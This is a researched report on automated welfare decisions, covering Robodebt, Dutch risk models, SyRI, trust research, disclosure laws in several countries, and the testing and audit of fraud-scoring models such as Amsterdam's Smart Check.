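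The public service survey started too late to show much about the scheme's effect on trust. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025* (2025) dates its first pilot to November 2018 and its baseline to March 2019, two years after newspapers had reported the false debts. The baseline therefore includes any damage the scheme had already done to trust in Centrelink. Centrelink came last for trust in the commission's 2023 report on 17 services, with 63%, according to YourLifeChoices' *Public service departments you trust the most*. Robodebt may have contributed to that ranking, but so may long phone queues. By 2025, Centrelink's score for trust, satisfaction or both had risen by more than five points in a year.

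National surveys are also a poor way to measure trust among the people who were harmed. Carney counts 526,000 people with false debts, about 2.6% of Australia's roughly 20 million adults. If all of them had trusted the government and then stopped, national trust would have fallen by about 2.6 points, less than the four-point rise in trust in public services in 2024–25. The 44,000 parents whom the Dutch government has compensated are about 0.3% of Dutch adults, or three people in a poll of 1,000, so a national poll would not detect even a complete loss of trust among them.

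It therefore remains unclear whether the scandals had a large or lasting effect on trust beyond the people they harmed. The Dutch recovery operation has contact details for the parents it has compensated, so researchers could learn much more about the victims by surveying them repeatedly. In Australia, the public service survey could add one question asking whether respondents had a Robodebt. At 15,000 responses a year, it should reach nearly 400 people who did, enough to compare them with everyone else.

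People who stop claiming are harder to reach, and their absence can make an agency look better. Suppose 60 of an agency's 100 claimants trust it and 40 don't. If 20 of those who don't trust it give up their benefits, 60 of the remaining 80 trust the agency, so a survey of its users would show trust rising from 60% to 75% even though nobody has changed their mind. The agency would also be spending less. To measure how many people leave through distrust, researchers would need to start with people whose tax records, for example, suggest they are entitled to a benefit, and ask those who don't claim it why not.

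### Experiments with explanations and human checks

Experiments, unlike surveys, can separate the effect of a good system on trust from the effect of a good impression. Researchers describe the same decision to everyone and vary only what people learn about it. Any difference in trust then comes from that information, not from the quality of the decision.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how trust is affected by giving outsiders access to an algorithm and by explaining its decision. The scenarios were a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations had the larger effect on trust, and some of that effect extended to the official who made the decision. The effects differed between the scenarios, so they may not apply to every kind of decision.

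Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations again raised trust, but this time access to the algorithm mattered too. FORRT's replication database records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Li and Sun (2025) ran two further experiments in *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* They started from the view that access and accountability make automated decisions seem more trustworthy, which they say researchers had not yet fully validated.

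The content of an explanation may matter less to public trust than whether the government gives one. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on recommendations from a police algorithm. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested whether it helped to tell people how they could get the result they wanted. An earlier conference abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the effect of this addition as "limited but real". Overall, the researchers concluded that any form of explanation raised trust and changed how people behaved. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's visible effort to explain.

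If that is right, a trustworthy agency gains little over an untrustworthy one by explaining itself, because either can make the effort. An explanation could still be good evidence for a reader who can check it. A casual worker who read "we divided your yearly income by 26" in her letter would have seen exactly what was wrong with her debt, and should then have trusted the agency less.

The promise of a human check has a similar effect. *Ties of Trust* (2025) examined a tool that uses a large language model to analyse political speeches. Participants trusted the tool more when they learned that people checked its results. Learning that the checkers were data journalists did not lead participants to rate the tool as more accurate, and one participant doubted that people could judge politics objectively. This was a small part of a study unrelated to benefits. Still, the participants did not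 know how many errors the checkers caught, and human checkers can miss many, as Michigan's investigators did when they let through thousands of false accusations.

### Praise, warnings and trust in government

An experiment in Britain came closer to benefit decisions and gives clearer effect sizes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, recruited 1,201 people from an online panel, choosing the sample to resemble the UK population in age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 of them. Each person read one scenario about tax, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. Further versions kept the benefits but added a paragraph about one risk:

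- The government might become dependent on AI and lose its own skilled staff.
- People might be unable to challenge AI decisions fully.
- The AI's workings might be too opaque for anyone to assess.

After each scenario, participants rated statements such as "you can trust the government to make quick and good decisions". Reading about the benefits of AI raised their average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or about 0.36 standard deviations. It also increased their sense of losing control by about 0.25 standard deviations. The pattern was similar for all three subjects.

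Each warning pushed trust below the level for human officials. The sense of lost control rose much more sharply, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale to around 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

It was reasonable for these people to consider statements that AI reduces errors or that nobody can challenge its decisions, because both are relevant to whether they should trust it. But they could not check either statement, and an agency with a terrible system could publish the same favorable description. The experiment also measured opinions minutes after people had read about hypothetical systems, so it provides little evidence about how long the effects would last.

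The results imply that people will probably trust an agency less if it admits that its decisions are hard to challenge than if it says nothing. Wuttke and colleagues recommend telling the public openly how the government is dealing with such risks. That is good advice, but a minister who judges success by opinion polls has a reason to ignore it. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told parliament in January 2025 that "to take the public with us we must inspire confidence". A government can also inspire confidence by describing its systems more attractively, which usually costs less than fixing them.

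A rise in survey trust therefore cannot show that a safeguard works. If an agency announces that an official now reviews every debt and trust rises by five points, the announcement alone could have caused the rise, even if the officials never correct any debts. Asking people what would earn their trust, which Andrews calls the "ultimate test", is a sensible way to learn what they want from an agency, but someone still has to check whether the agency provides it.

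### Can people tell when a decision is wrong?

An experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, went further by including some wrong decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested different ways of explaining an algorithm's role in consumer credit decisions. Participants had to judge whether the decisions were mistaken. Some errors came from incorrect data about the applicant and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic.

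Explanations that listed the data the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry body AFIA. People welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025). Their confidence seems not to have reliably shown whether they could find the mistake.

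Benefit debts can contain both kinds of error. Deanna Amato's had a wrong starting date, which is faulty data, and was calculated by averaging, which is faulty logic. If the FCA's result carried over to benefits, a list of inputs might have helped claimants question the averaging but made them more likely to miss the wrong date. This would need testing before anyone relied on it, since people know much more about their own jobs than about an invented loan applicant. But the result shows why an agency should test its letters by counting the errors readers find, not by asking whether they liked the letter.

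### Does it matter anyway whether people feel heard?

There is a good case for caring about perceived fairness even where it is no guide to accuracy. In his work on procedural justice, the psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people judge authorities largely by how they reach decisions. On this view, people are more willing to accept a decision, even an unfavorable one, if they had a chance to speak and the authority treated them neutrally and with respect. Grimmelikhuijsen's experiment drew on the same body of theory.

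Governments benefit from this willingness. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* notes that trusted governments find it easier to carry out reforms without heavy enforcement. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that only 31% of respondents to the 2025 survey felt that their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does.

Respect also matters to claimants, regardless of what it does for the government. An official who listens to a frightened person treats her better than one who does not, even if the result is the same. Listening can also improve the result, because a claimant knows which months she worked.

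But cooperation is only good for the claimant if the demand is correct. When the department rechecked Amato's debt and sent her its calculations, she agreed to a payment plan for money she did not owe. A warmer letter might have persuaded more people to do the same. Procedural justice makes correct decisions easier to accept, but it can also stop people from appealing when the system is faulty.

An agency should always treat people respectfully, but it should not assume a decision was right because they accepted it. A better sign that it listens is how often what claimants say changes the result. If thousands of people explain that their work was seasonal and not one debt changes, the agency has let them speak but ignored what they said.

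### A study that would show trust following quality

To find out whether trust follows quality, researchers have to vary the quality. They could give participants an invented work history and a small sum of real money, then have a program demand some of it back. For half of the participants, the program would use actual fortnightly earnings, and for the other half it would average them. Within each half, some people would get only the demand, some a friendly explanation, and some a figure for how many of the program's past debts a tribunal had cancelled. The researchers would record how many people trusted the program and how many challenged it. The most useful measure would be

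trust gap = share who trust the sound program − share who trust the faulty one

The table shows invented results.

| What participants receive | Trust the sound program | Trust the faulty program | Trust gap | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demand only | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 47.5% |
| A friendly explanation | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 62.5% |
| The share of past debts cancelled | 70% | 25% | 45 points | 47.5% |

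The friendly explanation made people trust both programs more, and only the cancellation figures helped them tell the programs apart. An ordinary survey would report only the last column, where the explanation looks like a success and the cancellation figures seem to have had no effect.

Such a study would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual level of statistical significance. It would also be artificial, since participants would not be risking their rent.

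An agency could also study real cases, using faulty rules it discovers in the course of its work rather than deliberately exposing anyone to one. If claimants had agreed to let researchers link their survey answers to their case files, the researchers could check what claimants said while the agency was wrongly charging them. They would compare those answers with the answers of similar claimants whom the rule did not affect, and include people who had since stopped claiming. If both groups had trusted the agency equally, their trust was not following the quality of its decisions.

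## What do the law and disclosure rules now require?

If claimants can't tell from a letter whether an agency has calculated their debt correctly, someone else must be able to examine the calculation. Several governments now have rules meant to make that possible, but few would fully cover a fixed-rule program like Robodebt, and some of the strongest do not apply yet.

### Five requirements

Rules on automated decisions mostly draw on the same five requirements. An agency may need a statute that lets a computer make a decision the law otherwise leaves to an official. Before using a system, it may have to write an impact assessment, which sets out whom the system may harm and how the agency will prevent that. It may have to tell the person affected that it used a computer, and give her reasons specific enough to dispute. It may also have to list the system in a public register.

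The last column of the table is a judgement about what each requirement could have done under Robodebt.

| Requirement | What it protects | Likely effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Parliament's control over which decisions a computer may make | None, because the law already allowed computers to decide |
| Impact assessment | People whom the system would harm before anyone could complain | Large, if assessors had compared averaged debts with real ones |
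| Notice | A person's chance to respond in time | Small, unless the notice mentioned averaging |
| Contestable reasons | The correctness of one person's decision | A casual worker could have seen why her debt was wrong |
| Public register | People who never complain, because outsiders can examine the system for them | Lawyers could have challenged averaging in 2016, if the register gave the rule |

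Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. This permission did not make Robodebt lawful, because the scheme had no lawful way of working out the debt.

### The risk model that Dutch judges could not see

A Dutch case from 2020 is the clearest example of what secrecy does to a court. Under a law in force since 2014, Dutch public bodies could use a system called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. It was separate from the tax authority's risk model for childcare allowance. It worked roughly like this:

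1. A group of public bodies asked the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project.
2. A data-processing organisation combined their records, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, housing, education, debts and benefits.
3. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate examined the people whom the model had flagged.
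4. The ministry sent "risk reports" on some of them to the public bodies, which could then investigate.

Civil-rights groups and a trade union sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance between the interference and its purpose. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate purpose, but to assess the balance they also needed to know how far SyRI intruded and how well its safeguards worked. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour.

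The claimants said SyRI involved data mining and self-learning software, while the state described a simple comparison of files. The court could not decide who was right because it had no verifiable information. It also could not rule out discrimination, a serious concern because officials had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods.

Statistics about the results would not have been enough. Suppose a model flags 200 households and investigators find fraud in 20 of them. A judge who sees only those totals can't tell whether the model picked households that used too little water for the number of people registered there or households with foreign surnames.

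The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not correct a mistake. Although parliament had expressly authorised SyRI, the court held that the legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding effect. The government did not appeal. The judgment does not ban fraud models, and it left open whether other safeguards could make up for some secrecy.

### Australia: a recommendation still waiting for a law

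In Recommendation 17.1, the Robodebt Royal Commission urged the Australian government to consider one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Commission said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review. It also said departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they use automated decision-making and how it works, and should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 concerned a body to audit automated systems.

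The existing rules vary from statute to statute. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper, counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decision-making. Some merely permit it, while newer ones add safeguards. The information regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, later counted 64 statutes. The two bodies may have counted differently, but the government has no single agreed list of laws that let a computer decide.

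In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that legislation authorises to use automated decision-making (ADM). *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, which the OAIC published in January 2026, reports that only four disclosed using ADM to make decisions. Nine others mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how it uses ADM. Services Australia, one of the four, listed services where it may use automation and described three broad types, but none of the four explained how their automation worked in practice.

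The 19 other agencies were not necessarily hiding their use of automation, because an agency may have authority to automate and never use it. The regulator did not ask them whether they used it, and found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two.

The OAIC thinks the Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish this information, and it has since updated its guidelines to carry out the report's recommendations (OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30*). The Act also forbids an agency from applying an unpublished rule to someone's disadvantage if knowing the rule would have let them lawfully avoid that disadvantage. A worker might have kept every payslip if she had known that the department averaged incomes, so she could arguably have relied on this protection, but only after discovering the rule.

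From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will also have to state what kinds of personal information computer programs use and what types of decisions they make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. As Carney points out, these disclosures may reveal that an agency uses ADM but not how the system works.

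### The promised framework and the private member's bill

The government consulted on a general framework for automated decision-making (ADM) between November 2024 and January 2025, and received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 ministers announced in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework with tighter rules for ADM in federal agencies. The announcement gave no date and no list of duties. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, pointed out that the royal commission had recommended such a framework three years earlier. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a clear code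 of practice across the public service. A code could be much weaker than a statute, depending on what happens to an agency that ignores it.

The bill Kate Chaney MP introduced on 7 September 2026 would apply one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. According to her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), agencies would have to tell people when they had used automation to decide an outcome, and officials could override the computer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks and could not automate most discretionary judgements. The bill would not authorise automation, so an agency would still need permission from another law.

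Neither plan is law. The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill, and OPAX lists no stage after the day she introduced it. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said in September that the department was still consulting on its own framework.

### Britain: permission with safeguards

Britain now permits fully automated significant decisions, subject to safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed a general ban that had narrow exceptions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

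An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer meaningful human intervention. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists these safeguards and notes that ministers can vary or expand them by regulation. Before the Act passed, the Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* warned that ministers could exempt systems from safeguards altogether.

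The loosening matters less for benefits than it might for banks, because the old ban already exempted decisions authorised by law, and the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf. Stricter limits also remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims involve.

The larger gap is that the rules apply only when a decision is significant and no person was meaningfully involved, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. If Britain's tax authority is right that its staff made the decisions to suspend child benefit, a family in the same position today would have none of these four safeguards, even though a data match led to the suspension. The data protection regulator must now prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision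 making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). The code could clarify such borderline cases.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the closest thing Britain has to a public register. Central government bodies are supposed to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The government made this mandatory in 2024 through policy, not statute. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were available in January 2025. There are more now, but without a complete list of the tools in use, outsiders can't work out what share of them have published records.

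A bill from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, would make impact assessments and transparency standards legally binding on public authorities (UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*). It had passed the Lords and reached the Commons by September 2025, but had not become law.

### The European Union: strong duties from December 2027

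The EU has kept the ban that Britain dropped, along with its exceptions, in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People subject to a fully automated decision are also entitled to meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a complex description of an algorithm does not satisfy this right, because the person must be able to understand the explanation (Hogan Lovells).

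The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems in particular. It classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The system's maker must test it, document it and manage its risks. The agency that uses it must:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the regulator of the results;
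- assign competent people to oversee it;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- register its use in an EU database;
- tell people that it uses the system to make decisions about them, or to help make them;
- explain, if an affected person asks, what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed the main ones to 2 December 2027. An authority that already has a system in use by then has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.

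On paper, the EU AI Act is the most complete set of rules discussed here, and it would cover a self-learning model like the Dutch one for childcare allowance. It probably would not cover Robodebt, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as dividing a yearly income by 26. A benefits agency could therefore have fewer duties for a crude program than for a sophisticated one, even if the crude one did more harm. The GDPR also covers programs that follow fixed rules, but its strongest protections apply only when the decision is fully automated.

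### Canada and the Dutch register

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers simple programs as well as AI. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels. The department must publish the results, give notice and explain decisions. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal government instruction, so enforcement depends mainly on the government itself.

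The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after both SyRI and the childcare scandal, but publication was voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The lack of an entry was therefore poor evidence that the government had no system to list.

### Carney's thought experiment

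Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining two new schemes. One has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The other runs on a learned model or a large language model and has similarly attractive projected savings. He asks four questions about a citizen facing such a scheme.

If the system was flawed, she might learn that the agency had used automated decision-making, but probably not how it worked. If the crucial details were in cabinet documents, they would be automatically exempt from freedom of information requests, because the government rejected the royal commission's call to end that exemption. Under Robodebt, even Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister in both Federal Court challenges, could not find out the full method. Agencies must also publish statements about their use of AI, but Carney cites a February 2026 evaluation that found patchy compliance.

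She could in principle challenge the decision, and the tribunal charges social security claimants nothing. But Carney calculates that only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached external review. The tribunal head's later count of 545 rulings on averaging would make it about one in 1,460. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews. The department has since replaced the first with an explanation from a subject expert, which Carney fears people will mistake for another compulsory step.

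She may also find that the harmful step does not legally count as a decision. Australian courts generally use that word only for the final outcome of a process. For decades, a statistical formula has sorted unemployed Australians into employment services, from online self-help to intensive support. People have to meet the requirements of their assigned service to keep their payments. The formula is secret, the government publishes no figures on its accuracy, and the tribunal cannot review its result. The government said in May 2026 that it would replace the formula.

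Carney finds the most improvement in the chance that one successful challenge will lead to a general correction. Once the tribunal's president has reported a systemic problem, the department has three months to say what it has done about it, though it can meet that deadline without fixing anything.

Timing also limits what a tribunal can do. If one letter in 2,000 led to a hearing, a scheme sending 20,000 letters a week would produce about ten hearings for each week's letters, which should be enough for an alert tribunal to notice a pattern. But if the first case took six months to reach a hearing, the agency would have sent 520,000 letters by then.

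Carney has good reason to doubt that the government would remedy a flaw once it was exposed. Australia's targeted compliance framework penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. In April 2022 the law changed to give officials discretion over cancelling payments, which had been compulsory. The automated system continued as before, including while the royal commission was hearing evidence about Robodebt. After the responsible department recognised the problem, it took ten months to pause the cancellations. For more than three years it also failed to introduce a "digital protection framework" that a 2022 Act required. The Ombudsman reported these failures in August 2025, but the new tribunal had neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone.

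### Beyond individual rights

Carney concludes that individual rights are necessary but not enough to deal with errors on this scale. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. The compliance framework supports his case for enforcement, because the department had a statutory duty to protect people and ignored it for years.

Carney is sceptical of the usual alternative, consulting users before launch. Governments keep large savings measures secret until budget day, so consultation starts after the predicted savings are in the budget. He suggests launching such schemes as trials that the government can still change. The finance department would have to accept from the start that the savings might shrink, which would be politically hard.

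Carney also opposes tying safeguards to levels of risk in welfare, because an agency can easily treat an error as minor when the amount is small. He cites the dispute over dividing pay between benefit fortnights, which involved at least 100,000 wrong payments. As an illustration, an error that cost each person A$8 a fortnight would add up over five years to A$1,040 each, or A$104 million for 100,000 people.

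This is a good objection to judging risk by the size of a single payment, but not to every system of risk levels. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by treating benefit decisions as high-risk whatever the amount. A regulator with limited staff also has to choose what to examine first, and could rank systems by the total harm they might do before anyone noticed. Carney argues for the regulator mostly on the grounds that everything else failed, and has no example of such a body stopping a scheme like Robodebt.

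### Cost, fraud and trade secrets

The Attorney-General's Department sets out agencies' reasons to resist full disclosure in its consultation paper. One is cost, because a framework that covered every administrative action would impose duties on steps that do not directly affect anyone's rights. This is a fair reason to exempt a program that sorts incoming mail, but not a program that can start a process leading to a debt.

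The department also worries that fraudsters who know the full rules could shape their claims to get the result they want. That risk is small for rules that calculate a payment or debt, because they should follow from legislation that anyone can read, so publishing them gives a cheat little new information. Keeping averaging secret did nothing to prevent fraud. The risk is greater for the indicators used to select people for investigation, because someone who knows that low water use attracts attention can leave a tap running. An agency could reasonably withhold these indicators from the public while showing them to a court or an independent examiner.

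The third concern is that published rules may expose a supplier's trade secrets. Carney replies that a government should buy only systems it can disclose, or build its own even if that costs more. He thinks claimants should not lose their right to an explanation because of a contract they never signed. His approach seems right for payment rules, where the supplier is mostly turning public law into code. It could be expensive for a general-purpose AI model, which few governments could build, and disclosing the model's inner workings might not explain a decision to anyone.

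The consultation paper allows broader exemptions than these arguments justify. Under each of its options, an agency could be exempt from safeguards as well as disclosure if publication would reveal a trade secret or affect national security. But an agency with a good reason to hide a formula can still assess the formula's impact in advance and correct mistakes.

Under the EU court's 2025 ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. This is a better compromise than in the SyRI case, where the Dutch state would not show its model even to the judges.

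## Can testing and independent audit catch a bad system in time?

A judge or regulator who gets to see a secret model still has to work out whether it is any good. Agencies often cite the model's accuracy, which can be high even when most of the people it flags are innocent.

### Why accuracy figures mislead

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims.

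| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 89,800 claims, so the agency can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But 9,800 of the 11,400 people it flags, or 86%, are honest. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, so even a fairly low error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate and catch no fraud. For half its flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 1.6% of honest claims.

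Whether such a model is acceptable depends on what the agency does with a flag. A flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, so the model is useful for choosing whom to phone. But if the agency stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim, 9,800 honest people lose their income. An auditor should ask what share of flagged people turned out to be honest, and what they had to go through to prove it.

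That share can be hard to measure, because an agency usually learns the truth only about claims it investigates. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents each make mistakes in 5% of their applications. Officials check 1,000 applications from the first group and find 50 mistakes, and check 200 from the second and find 10. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would wrongly rate parents in the first group as five times as likely to make mistakes, and a test against the same records would appear to confirm this. To find the error, the agency has to check a random sample of all applications, including those the model did not flag.

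### Risk scores for Dutch parents

The Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare allowance learned from past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority did not need the nationality data its model used, and that using it was discriminatory. Parents' entitlement depended on lawful residence, which many foreigners have. The regulator also found that the tax authority had kept unnecessary records of Dutch people's second nationalities and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, three years after the period for which it had established that the model used nationality. Parliament's 2024 inquiry, which also examined the discriminatory risk profiles, concluded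 that the state had violated people's fundamental rights.

Journalists who later investigated Amsterdam's welfare model report that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. That figure does not show how much the model contributed, because officials also picked out whole groups by hand. Deleting the nationality indicator would not have proved the model fair, because other facts about a person, such as her neighbourhood, can be statistically linked to her origins. A tester therefore has to compare how often the model wrongly flags people from different groups.

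### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made that comparison. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen applications for welfare benefits. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

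Normally, an Amsterdam caseworker reads each application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to eventually take over this first screening, and hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

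The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each piece of information affects the score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 pieces of information such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity.

The city defined fairness as wrongly investigating honest people from different groups at similar rates. Other reasonable definitions can conflict with this one. Suppose 4% of one group's applications and 2% of another's are fraudulent, and in both groups the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applications. The model meets the city's definition, but its flags are right 25% of the time in the first group and only 14% of the time in the second.

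In the first test, in May 2022, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in its training. Suppose, for example, that the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, 40 of whom made serious errors, and 100 Western applicants, 20 of whom did. If each non-Western error counts as 0.75 of a case and each Western error as 1.5, both groups have 30 errors. If the correct applications are balanced in the same way, nationality no longer predicts errors in the training data. After the city reweighted its own data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants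 equally often in tests.

### Why the city dropped Smart Check

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city removed some variables in response, including age. The council still asked it in March 2022 to stop the project altogether, writing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". The council had thus identified the base-rate problem more than a year before the pilot.

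The city tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was still biased in the pilot and no more effective than the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center adds that its biases included one against women, whereas the first version had been biased against men. The city then scrapped the system.

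Reweighting removes a pattern from old records, but new applicants may not resemble the old ones. A correction for nationality can also change how the model treats women, because all the scores shift together. A short pilot will detect only fairly large biases. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of honest men and 12% of honest women, a test would need about 3,800 honest people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

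Smart Check is a good example of testing that worked. The city compared the model with the existing process, tried it for a few months with people checking every flag, and abandoned it when it did not do better. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to "see if it was going to work", and he seems to have been sincere. However, the city has been less candid in its public register. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

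Amnesty International concludes from such cases that governments should not use AI at all for decisions like these. Its report *Automating Suspicion* (2026), which covers nine countries, calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow it under strict conditions. Amsterdam's test of its own staff complicates the case for a ban, because the city dropped its model but still relied on caseworkers with biases of their own. The city could act on that finding without an algorithm, for example by sending a random sample of applications to a second caseworker.

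### Rotterdam, where outsiders did the testing

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a fraud model and investigated hundreds of them every year because of their scores. The model used their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. The city's audit office warned in 2021 that some of this information could bias the results, and the city stopped using the model that year.

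Journalists at Lighthouse Reports provided the full evidence. They spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code, then ran their own experiments on them. In 2023 they reported bias against groups including women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. By then the city had been scoring people for about four years.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that the bias in Rotterdam's model, which fell especially on migrant mothers in deprived areas, was visible beforehand in the categories the model used. They date the end of the model to 2023, after the investigation. Their argument is persuasive for Rotterdam, where anyone could have questioned a language score before the city built the model. But Amsterdam left out the obvious categories, and its first version was still biased. Reading the list of inputs is easy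 and will catch some bad models, but the agency also has to test the results.

Outside pressure often comes late. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, mostly after putting them into use, and were still running the other 16. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and nobody in the state government could explain an individual's cut when asked. Ending its use took three years and a court ruling. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 60% success rate is weak evidence about algorithms that nobody has noticed.

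### Who can audit a government system

Several kinds of body examine these systems, with very different powers. The table describes typical arrangements, which vary between countries.

| Who | How they get evidence | What they can do about a bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Government audit offices | Legal access to public bodies' records | Report to parliament or a city council |
| Ombudsmen | Requests and, if necessary, formal notices | Recommend changes |
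| Data protection regulators | Powers to demand information about the use of personal data | In the EU, fine the agency or ban the processing |
| Journalists and academic researchers | Disclosure laws, leaks and cooperation | Publish |
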